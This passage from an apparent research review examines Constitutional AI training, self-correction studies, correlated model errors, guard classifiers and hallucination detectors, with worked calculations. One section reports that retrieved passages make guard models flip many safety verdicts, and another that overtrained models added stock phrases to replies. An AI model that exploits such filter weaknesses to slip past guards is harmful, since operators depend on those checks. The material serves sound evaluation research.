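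*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known constitutional method. The researchers, at Anthropic, wanted a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers. They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and used it to produce training data for a new model.

1. Give the helpful model a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, and sample its answer.
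2. Draw one of 16 principles at random and ask the model to criticise the answer by that principle.
3. Ask the model to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new principles until there are four revisions.
5. Fine-tune a base model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.
6. Have the fine-tuned model write two answers to a prompt.
7. Show both to a judging model with a principle from a second list of 16, and record the probability it gives to each being the better answer.
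8. Train a reward model on these judgments and on human judgments of helpfulness.
9. Use reinforcement learning to move the fine-tuned model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts used in the first five steps, and a model wrote the rest. The reward model then learned from 182,831 AI judgments of harmlessness and 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness.

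In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. The critique is that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and the revised answer advises against it. Neither the critique nor the revision mentions whether the app exists. The principle covered only harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal content.

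The other critique principles are similar, and none of the 16 is about whether a claim is true. Two of the 16 principles for ranking answers mention honesty, both alongside helpfulness and harmlessness. The principles were drawn at random, so about one comparison in eight would have used one of these two.

### What the experiment measured

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to two models at a time and choose the better reply, collecting 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the constitutional models were less harmful than models trained with human feedback alone. Honesty came up only in a test of whether models could serve as judges. That test used 438 pairs of answers, about half of which dealt mainly with subtle kinds of harm. The researchers did not count false claims in the finished assistant's answers.

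The researchers read some of the critiques and found that many were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made no noticeable difference. A bad critique does little damage here because the request to remove harmful content already specifies what to change. When the model is checking facts, a bad critique can lead it to replace a correct date with a wrong one.

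In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues also object that nobody had told the model to avoid harmful content when it wrote its first answers. Including that instruction at the start might have produced some of the same improvement. The results are therefore weak evidence that a model can find mistakes in its best work, although the objection doesn't undermine the procedure as a way of producing training data.

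When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing an answer, it usually gave its choice a probability close to 100%. Models trained on those judgments gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%, which kept the judge's choice but removed most of its stated certainty.

### Principles about uncertainty

A developer could use the same procedure with principles about uncertainty. Bai and colleagues suggest, for example, training an assistant to add strong caveats to certain kinds of advice. OpenAI's Model Spec already includes the principle that signalling uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong.

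The critic can apply such a principle only if it can identify doubtful answers. If it can't, training may teach the assistant to hedge everything. Similarly, when Bai and colleagues overtrained their models for harmlessness, the models began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. A stock caveat on every factual answer would technically satisfy an uncertainty principle, but it wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

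Publishing a principle also doesn't show that a model follows it. GPT-5.5 gave far more wrong answers than abstentions on AA-Omniscience, which suggests that it follows OpenAI's principle poorly. This evidence is indirect, because some of the wrong answers may have included a hedge. A direct test would compare how often a model expresses doubt when it is wrong with how often it does so when it is right.

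### Asking a model to check its own answer

Developers can also use critique after training, by asking a model to review an answer before the user sees it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of the time. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. The questions included school mathematics problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA.

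Earlier studies reported large gains from such reviews, but they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never had a chance to change a correct first answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the test both with and without the key.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews stopped by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
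| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the key, every model's accuracy fell. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the mathematics problems, but when it changed an answer, it more often turned a right one into a wrong one than the reverse. The accuracy of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on the same problems.

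The answer key can produce a gain even if the model's reviews are worthless. CommonsenseQA questions have five options. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of them wrong at first and was told which ones from the answer key. Random guesses among the other four options would have corrected a quarter of those errors, adding about 6 percentage points to its score. A second guess among the remaining three would have added another 6, bringing the score to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

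Some of the losses without the answer key are small. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 200 questions from each of these sets, so its fall from 95.5% to 89.0% is a net loss of 13 answers. The wording of the request also mattered. When asked just to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4 Turbo lost only one answer in 200 on each test. The most cautious reading is that these models gained nothing from reviewing their answers and could lose a lot of accuracy if the request pushed them to find faults.

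Weak instructions for the first answer can also make a review look useful. In an earlier study, a model had to write text containing a given set of words, and reviewing its drafts raised its score from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put clearer instructions in the original request, the first draft scored 81.8%, and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1%.

Kamoi and colleagues found the same two flaws across the research up to May 2024. They concluded that no major study had shown a model improving its best first answer on general tasks just by prompting itself for feedback. Models could usually correct an answer when they had reliable feedback, so the difficulty was producing it.

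The exceptions were tasks in which checking is much easier than answering. If a user asks for politicians born in New York, a model has to produce a whole list, but it can then check each name by answering a separate question about where that person was born. This catches a wrong name only if the model answers the separate question correctly.

### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

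When a model's review misses an error, the model may not know the right answer, or it may know it but not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by showing a model the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user writes that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, that sentence appears at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the mistake only when the user makes it must know the right answer.

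Tsui expresses the difference as a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share of errors corrected in its own text ÷ share corrected in the user's text)

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in the user's text and 28% of the same errors in its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28 ÷ 0.80, or 65%. Across 14 openly available models that answer without a separate reasoning phase, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The mistakes ranged from trivial sums to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions. Two commercial models had smaller but still large blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

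Tsui traces the problem to the examples used in post-training. People who write these examples usually submit a clean final version, so the examples contain hardly any corrections. In five common collections of instruction data, the typical example had no words that introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while the typical example in a collection written by reasoning models had 170.

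Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. This shows that the models often had the knowledge they needed. But every answer in the test contained an error, so the test couldn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one. It therefore doesn't show that developers should add the word to every answer. Huang and colleagues' models started with many right answers, and when they reconsidered, they lost more right answers than they gained.

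Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a similar effect on confidence. They showed six open models each of the four options for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the option was to be correct. The models were more confident in the same option when it appeared as their own reply. The average increase was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high".

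The four options exclude one another, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The actual total was 135% to 243% when the options came from the user and 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own, depending on the method. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods.

These gaps need not contradict the evidence that models tend to agree with users. In this experiment, the user provides a question with an answer filled in and asks whether the answer is correct, without ever claiming to believe it. This puts a different kind of pressure on the model than insisting on a wrong date would.

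As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence score. This needs no retraining and improved calibration in nearly every case. It may help a filter less, because a filter has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the researchers generally saw no clear difference between the two in how confidence behaved.

### Errors that a model misses wherever they appear

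Tsui's main result comes from mistakes that the researcher planted. They help isolate the effect of who seems to have written the text, but they aren't the errors a model makes by itself. A model that would never write 1 + 1 = 3 has a good chance of recognising the mistake.

Tsui therefore also collected mathematical and factual mistakes that models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could have corrected that share in their own output but didn't. They missed the rest even in a user's message, probably in many cases because they didn't know the right answer.

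The basic weakness of critique without outside evidence is that the check can repeat the original mistake. Suppose a model has learned from its training data that a person was born on 3 July, when the true date is in autumn. It gives 3 July when asked for the birthday. When asked to check that answer, it draws on the same training data, which again supports 3 July. A written principle requiring accuracy doesn't help, because the answer matches what the model has learned.

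A guess that changes when the question is repeated, such as DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday, is easier to catch. In Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, a model only had to abstain when its answers disagreed. Huang and colleagues' models had to produce a replacement answer, which requires finding the correct one.

In the constitutional method, an error that the critic misses can spread, because the revised answer goes into the training set and the next model learns from it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe this risk for all model-generated training data. Their concern also applies to the judging step, because a judge that is confidently wrong about a fact will reward the answer that makes the same mistake.

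### How much a second check adds

A second model might know what the first one doesn't. How much it helps depends on whether the two miss the same errors:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If two checks each miss 20% of errors, the first lets 20 out of 100 through. If the checks are independent, the second misses 20% of those 20, which leaves 4. If they tend to miss the same errors, and the second misses 60% of those 20, 12 remain.

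In the worse case, the second check can still miss 20% of all errors, if it misses 12 of the 20 that got past the first check and 8 of the 80 that the first check caught. Testing each check separately would therefore give the same results for the good pair and the bad pair. To tell the pairs apart, a developer has to run both checks on the same errors and count how many get past both.

Extra checks also block more correct answers. If two independent checks each wrongly flag 10% of correct answers, and either can block an answer, together they block 19%. If they always flag the same correct answers, they block only 10%, so overlap between checks, which makes them catch fewer errors, also makes them block fewer correct answers.

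Copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's solutions to the GSM8K problems over two rounds, which took nine responses per problem. The final answers were right 83.0% of the time, against 76.7% for a single answer. But taking the most common of nine separate answers, with no criticism, gave 88.2%, so the benefit came from having several attempts.

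### Whether different models make different mistakes

Models from different companies also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard run by Stanford. On questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

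The 60% in this result is a different quantity from the 60% in the example above. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often a second model is wrong when the first is. We need both rates to estimate how many errors a second model would let through. Suppose the checking model answers each question itself and objects whenever its answer differs. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the first model got wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it will pass 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the errors. If its wrong answers matched the first model's only by chance, it would pass about 17%.

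Choosing a model from another company helps only a little. Kim and colleagues found that, on the Stanford leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy had a stronger effect. They estimate that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. This is a problem for anyone who wants a capable critic, because the most capable models make the most similar errors.

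Part of the agreement may come from faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the true one, and their agreement will count as a shared error on the leaderboard. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others. Neither explanation seems likely to account for all of the agreement, because models built on the same architecture agreed about 8 points more often on the second leaderboard, which suggests that shared components lead to shared mistakes.

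Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The grading model overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it inflated scores especially for models from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. This underrating limits how useful a weaker critic can be for a stronger writer, at least when both rely on memory.

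### Outside evidence

Critique works better when the critic can consult something other than its training data. A calculator, a test run or a retrieved document doesn't depend on the model's mistaken memory. In the studies that Kamoi and colleagues reviewed, models improved programs after running them and reading the results, improved logical arguments and proofs with software that checks each step, and corrected factual answers after searching the web. Of the conditions for successful correction, the studies agreed most widely on reliable feedback of this kind.

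Some studies let the model search only when it was correcting an answer, although it could have searched before writing the first one. The corrected answers may well be better, but these studies can't show that critique added anything beyond the search. Running a program is a fairer test of critique, because the program has to be written before it can be run.

Kamoi and colleagues acknowledge that a draft can sometimes help a checker find better evidence. If a model answers that someone was born on 3 July, the checker can search for that exact claim, which it couldn't do before the model answered.

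### Trained critics

Developers can also train a model to criticise instead of just asking it to. By 2024 this had worked in many tasks, though it usually took a lot of data. Kamoi and colleagues list one model that learned to criticise summaries from about 100,000 pieces of human feedback, and another that learned from 178,000 pieces written by ChatGPT. Feedback from a stronger model is cheap, but it isn't available to a developer whose own model is the strongest. In a few cases a small trained critic helped a much larger model. One critic learned from 20,000 to 30,000 artificial examples of mistakes in mathematics, logic and moral stories, and then gave feedback to GPT-3.5.

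In more recent work, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on only 5,306 worked examples that included errors and corrections, which reduced the model's blind spot for its own errors by 76%. Before this training, the model hardly ever corrected mathematics errors planted in its own text. Afterwards, it reached the right answer on 36% of them, and on 56% of those planted in the user's text. Nearly all the examples came from subjects other than mathematics, so the model had probably learned a habit of checking rather than new mathematical facts.

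Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Qwen3-14B recovered from 84% of the planted errors with its reasoning phase switched on and 12% with it switched off. This is an advance on the models that Huang and colleagues tested, and it weakens any general claim that models can't correct themselves. The improvement applies most clearly to mistakes that a model can detect by working through the steps again, and a fact such as someone's birthday has no steps to recheck.

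A model can also learn to judge its own ability before it answers. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. They determined the right choice for each problem by having the model attempt it five times. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was correct, while a science problem required at least three because the questions were multiple-choice and easier to guess.

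Simply asking the models to make this choice didn't work well. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices did better. The researchers measured this with macro F1, which gives equal weight to the "solve" and "pass on" decisions and equals 1 when every choice is right. Training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science. The larger Qwen3-14B improved only from 0.45 to 0.57 in science. The models solved problems about as well after this training as before.

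Other kinds of training damaged the ability that the model was supposed to assess. After Yang and colleagues trained the models to output only the correct decision, without any reasoning, the models kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science.

A model can also learn how often it succeeds without learning which problems it will solve. One version of Qwen3-4B, trained on explanations from a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems itself and could solve 81.8%. Yet only 79.0% of its choices were right, fewer than the 81.8% it would have got right by attempting every problem. The version trained with reinforcement learning made the right choice on 87.8% of the problems. Neither version could identify a false sentence in a finished answer, because both made their choice before writing an answer.

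## Detector studies: which errors output filters catch and miss

The errors that an output filter can catch depend on the signal it uses. Filters use five main kinds.

| Signal | How the filter gets it | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | A classifier compares the text with a written policy | False statements that break no rule in the policy |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | The model answers the same question several times | Errors that the model repeats every time |
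| Comparison with a source | Software checks each claim against a document | Claims that match a document that is itself wrong |
| Internal activations | A small classifier uses numbers from inside the model | Errors unlike those in the classifier's training data |
| Formal rules | A program tests the answer against exact conditions | Anything the rules don't express |

### Guard models and harm categories

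Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and its successors, label a request or a reply as safe or unsafe under a written policy. They are meant to flag a false statement only if it falls under one of the policy's categories. A wrong birthday isn't violent, hateful or sexual, so a guard that passes it is working as designed. An operator could add a category for false statements, but the guard, like a critic without outside evidence, would have only what it learned in training to check the date against.

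Researchers also test guards mostly on harmful content. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models on seven safety benchmarks. These benchmarks cover content such as violence, hate speech and sexual themes, so a high score is no evidence that a guard can catch a factual error such as a wrong date.

Guards also make confident errors when they classify text. A standard guard outputs a one-word verdict, and the probability of that word serves as its confidence. Lek and colleagues counted the wrong verdicts that guards gave with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, which was among the best at ranking unsafe text above safe text, made substantially more of these errors than the researchers' own guard. Its average calibration error was also higher, at 13.8% compared with 8.8%. Because the researchers were comparing their own guard with a rival, an independent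 test would carry more weight. If an operator sends only low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer, the reviewer will never see a mistake made at 95% confidence.

Some of the mistakes come from alarming words in harmless text. One benchmark contains only harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The guard WildGuard classified 77% of them correctly, and the smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian only 28%. Llama Guard 3 got 95% right, but it was worse than WildGuard overall at identifying harmful text on the other six benchmarks. The guard that Lek and colleagues built got 88% right. It estimates how well the whole text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe" and picks the better fit, instead of predicting a verdict word.

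A guard's verdict can also change when the surrounding text does. Many products look up documents and add them to the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) compared five guards' verdicts on 6,795 harmful requests with and without five Wikipedia passages added to each request. The passages did not change how harmful the requests were. Three of the guards were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were open models from OpenAI prompted to act as guards.

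With the passages added, the guards changed 10.9% of their verdicts on requests on average, and 72% of those changes replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 did worst. It changed its verdict on 24% of the harmful requests, missing about 22% that it had caught without the passages and catching about 2% that it had missed. When the guards classified replies, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers checked 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

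A single passage caused most of the effect. Giving the guards more reasoning effort, or telling them about the added context, helped only slightly. The study covered harmful content, so it doesn't show that fact-checking filters are equally unstable. But a filter that compares an answer with retrieved documents has to process both together, so its developers would need to test for the same fault.

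### How semantic entropy works

Many researchers try to catch factual errors by asking a model the same question several times and comparing its answers. A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. The best-known detector of this kind, semantic entropy, measures how widely the answers differ in meaning. It ignores differences in wording, so "3 July" and "He was born on 3 July" count as the same answer. Kuhn and co-authors introduced the measure in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues applied it to hallucinations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

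Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, set out a common version of the procedure:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, say ten, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
2. Compare each answer with the groups formed so far. A second model, trained to recognise logical implication, checks whether the answer implies a group's first member and the other way round. If both hold, the answer joins that group. If no group fits, it starts a new one.
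3. Calculate the share *p* of the answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy of those shares, −Σ p × ln p.
5. Flag the answer if the entropy is above a chosen cut-off.

Suppose a model gives 3 July five times, 15 June three times and 1 January twice. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the entropy is

0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 1.03

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Li and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which would give 1.49 bits, but the base doesn't affect the ranking of answers. Ten different dates would give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers.

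If the model gives the wrong answer, 3 July, all ten times, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 1 × ln 1 = 0. The calculation uses only the spread of the answers, so ten identical right answers also give zero, and no cut-off can separate the two cases.

Farquhar and colleagues present the method as a way to detect only some hallucinations, which they call confabulations. These are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning another attempt could easily produce a different one.

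### Wrong answers that never change

When Li and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B questions from SQuAD, a set based on Wikipedia articles, the model gave the same wrong answer ten times in about 12% of the cases where it was wrong. They counted only identical outputs, so the share with zero entropy is probably higher, since it also includes wrong answers that had the same meaning in different words.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They took a model's most likely answer and 15 sampled ones, and counted the most likely answer as a self-consistent error if it was wrong and all 16 answers had the same meaning.

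Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. For example, if a small model makes 30 varying errors and 5 self-consistent ones in 100 questions, and a larger model makes 10 and 5, the self-consistent share of errors rises from 14% to 33% even though the larger model is much more accurate. The tests used trivia and science questions and models released in 2024, so the trend may not extend to the largest current models.

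Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model to measure how well detectors work on each kind of error. Both sets contained correct answers, but the wrong answers were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
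| Probability of "True" when the model checks its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three on errors that vary and the worst on self-consistent ones, where its AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. A value below 0.5 means wrong answers tended to look safer than right ones. The low values follow from how the researchers selected the errors. If every wrong answer has an entropy of zero, a right answer can match that score but can't go lower. If 90% of right answers also have an entropy of zero, the AUROC is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, close to the measured average.

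Li and colleagues tried to make such errors visible by retraining the model. They paired each training question with several wordings of the correct answer, which encouraged the model to vary its responses. In some runs they also used preference training that favoured varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. They hoped the model would vary only its wording when it knew the answer, but vary the content when it didn't.

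Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers better after this training. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.84. But ordinary fine-tuning, without the varied answers, raised it to 0.80, so the variety accounts for less than half of the gain. For Llama-3-8B on NQ-Open, ordinary fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.745, and the full method added less than 0.01 to that.

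### Errors on questions that the model can answer

Models sometimes make confident errors even when they have learned the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors with a high confidence score, regardless of tone. They selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. Then they asked them again in a different setting, such as after a message written as if by a child wanting help with a school project, and collected the answers that were now wrong.

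One study measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. The cut-off for each measure was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still fell on the confident side of the cut-off.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by largely the same group, used more natural prompts and found a range of 9% to 43%. Even instructions to be accurate could trigger such errors. Llama-3.1-8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when asked to be truthful and accurate. The two papers share many models, questions and methods, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

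These percentages cover only errors on questions the model could answer, which are a small part of all its errors. Out of every 100 TriviaQA questions, Mistral-7B answered about 65 correctly every time and never answered 32 correctly. The natural prompts led to errors on about 5% of the 65, or roughly 3 questions. About 18% of those 3 errors, or around 0.6, had a high token probability. That is less than 2% of the roughly 35 total errors (the 32 plus the 3). The same calculation for Natural Questions, where the model could answer far fewer questions, also gives less than 2%.

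The true share of errors with high confidence scores must be larger, because some of the other 32 were probably confident too. Simhi and colleagues left those out because they wanted to show that a model can be confident in a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one. It isn't surprising that a model that has learned a wrong date gives that date with confidence.

Two further results suggest that the model had the right answer. The researchers shifted the model's internal numbers in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had answered before, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions it had never answered. The confident errors also recurred under different prompts more often than chance would predict.

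Instruction tuning made the scores less useful. About a fifth of these errors had a probability of 0.5 or more in the base version of Mistral-7B, while about a fifth had a probability of 0.9 or more in the instruction-tuned version. A developer who kept the base model's cut-off for the tuned model would let many more errors through.

*HACK* also tested ways of making a model abstain. Asking the model to reflect on its answer worked worst on confident errors. Methods based on certainty worked well on errors in general, but on confident errors they did only somewhat better than reflection. A developer who looked only at the overall result would miss this weakness.

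### What a filter does to 1,000 answers

A filter's usefulness also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a filter catches 80% of the wrong answers but also flags 10% of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The filter reduces the error rate among the answers that users see from 10% to 2.4% (20 out of 830). But more than half of the flagged answers are right, because there are nine times as many right answers as wrong ones to begin with. If the product blocks every flagged answer, it withholds 90 correct ones. If people review the flagged answers instead, they spend most of their time on correct ones.

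A larger share of the same filter's flags are false alarms when errors are rare. With 10 wrong answers in 1,000, it flags 8 of them and 99 right ones, so about 93% of its flags are false alarms. With 400 wrong answers in 1,000, it flags 320 of them and 60 right ones. Users then see the other 620 answers, of which 80, or 13%, are wrong. A developer can't infer either percentage from the AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common errors are.

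This example also assumes a strong filter. If its only output is "flag" or "pass", its AUROC is the average of the share of errors it catches (80%) and the share of correct answers it passes (90%). That gives 0.85, the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found for published methods. A filter that caught half of the errors with the same false alarm rate would have an AUROC of 0.70. It would pass 50 of the 100 errors, and only 36% of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

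A filter that relies on disagreement between repeated answers misses the errors a model makes every time. Suppose 12 of 100 wrong answers are the same every time, as in the test by Li and colleagues. If the filter catches 80 of the other 88, 20 errors get through, and 12 of those are errors the model will repeat. Their share rises from 12% of all errors to 60% of those that get through. A user who asks the question again to check will usually get the same wrong answer, and may trust it more as a result.

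### Scores that depend on the grading

To calculate a detector's AUROC, researchers first have to decide which answers are right. Many have used ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording designed to evaluate summaries. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much this choice can distort the results.

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, even if other words come between them. For a short factual question, the score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in both texts. A common rule counts an answer as correct if its score is at least 0.3. Suppose the reference is "3 July". The answer "As far as I can tell, he was born on 3 July" has 12 words and shares 2 with the reference, so its score is 4 ÷ 14, or 0.29, and it counts as wrong. The answer "3 June" shares one word and scores 2 ÷ 4,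 or 0.5, so it counts as right.

Long answers therefore tend to be marked wrong, whether or not they are true, and a detector that responds only to length will appear to find errors. The study regraded the answers of two small open models using GPT-4o mini as the judge. The largest change was for perplexity, a detector based on average token probability, whose AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 with Mistral-7B on NQ-Open.

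This is a 31% drop from the old score. The paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the new score. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the detector's margin above chance may be more informative. That margin fell by about three-quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

Not every score fell, and perplexity's rose from 0.733 to 0.789 with Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy's score changed less than those of most other detectors, and its AUROC under the new grading was between 0.70 and 0.83 across the two models and three question sets. But simple measures of answer length often did as well or better.

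The evidence for the new grading also has weaknesses. Three people checked 200 answers, and their verdicts agreed much better with GPT-4o mini than with ROUGE (0.72 compared with 0.14 on the paper's measure of agreement). The study deliberately sampled many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on a random sample. The study also counted refusals as hallucinations, so a detector scored higher for flagging "I don't know". Even so, AUROCs from papers with different grading methods can't be compared directly.

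### Probes of internal activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from these activations whether an answer is right. They grade a set of answers, record the activations at the last token of each one, and fit the probe to the grades. The probe can then score a new answer without needing more samples from the model.

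Probes do better than the other detectors on errors that the model repeats. The next table uses the same test sets and averages as the earlier one for Tan and colleagues. "Same questions" means that the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, and "other questions" means that it was trained on science and tested on trivia, or the reverse.

| Probe | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
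|---|---|---|
| Same questions | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Same questions, with a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Other questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Other questions, with a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The activations therefore contain some information about truth that the model's repeated answers don't. The results in *HACK* support this, since probes caught more of the high-confidence errors than prompting or certainty scores did. Training a probe on a larger share of such errors improved the result by 1% to 5%.

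For the rows with a second model, Tan and colleagues gave the question and the finished answer to another language model, recorded its activations, and trained a second probe on them. They then took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This works because models often don't share their most persistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Kim and colleagues found much more overlap between models, but they looked at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, which have few wrong options.

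Larger second models helped more. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a probe on the model's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised this to between 0.836 and 0.845, and adding one with about 70 billion raised it to between 0.869 and 0.879. With the largest Qwen model, the best weighting gave no weight to the original model's activations. A company could use that version to check answers from a commercial model whose activations it can't access, because the second model needs only the text. It would still have to grade a set of answers to train the probe, and run a model ten times the size of Qwen2.5-7B.

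The main weakness of probes is that part of what they learn from graded examples applies only to those examples, as the drop from 0.81 to 0.75 on unfamiliar questions shows. The tests used short factual answers, which one score can cover. In a long report, a single score wouldn't show which sentence is false.

Other detectors use attention, the part of the model's computation that determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, found that answer length explains much of these detectors' apparent success. Controlling for length lowered AUROCs by up to 0.28. The paper's main measure, which indicates how freely information flows between tokens, still had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84, but the attention pattern associated with errors changed with the subject. Attention was too concentrated for errors in HaluEval, a general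 set of hallucinations, and too spread out for those in MedHallu, a medical set.

A filter tuned on one of these sets could therefore flag correct answers instead of wrong ones on the other. Detectors that don't use activations can have the same problem with very small models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of the detectors, including semantic entropy, gave correct answers higher suspicion scores than wrong ones. The best one, in which the model evaluated its own answer, reached an AUROC of only 0.688. Before using any of these scores, a developer needs a graded sample from the intended use, if only to find out whether high or low scores indicate errors.

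### Checking answers against a source

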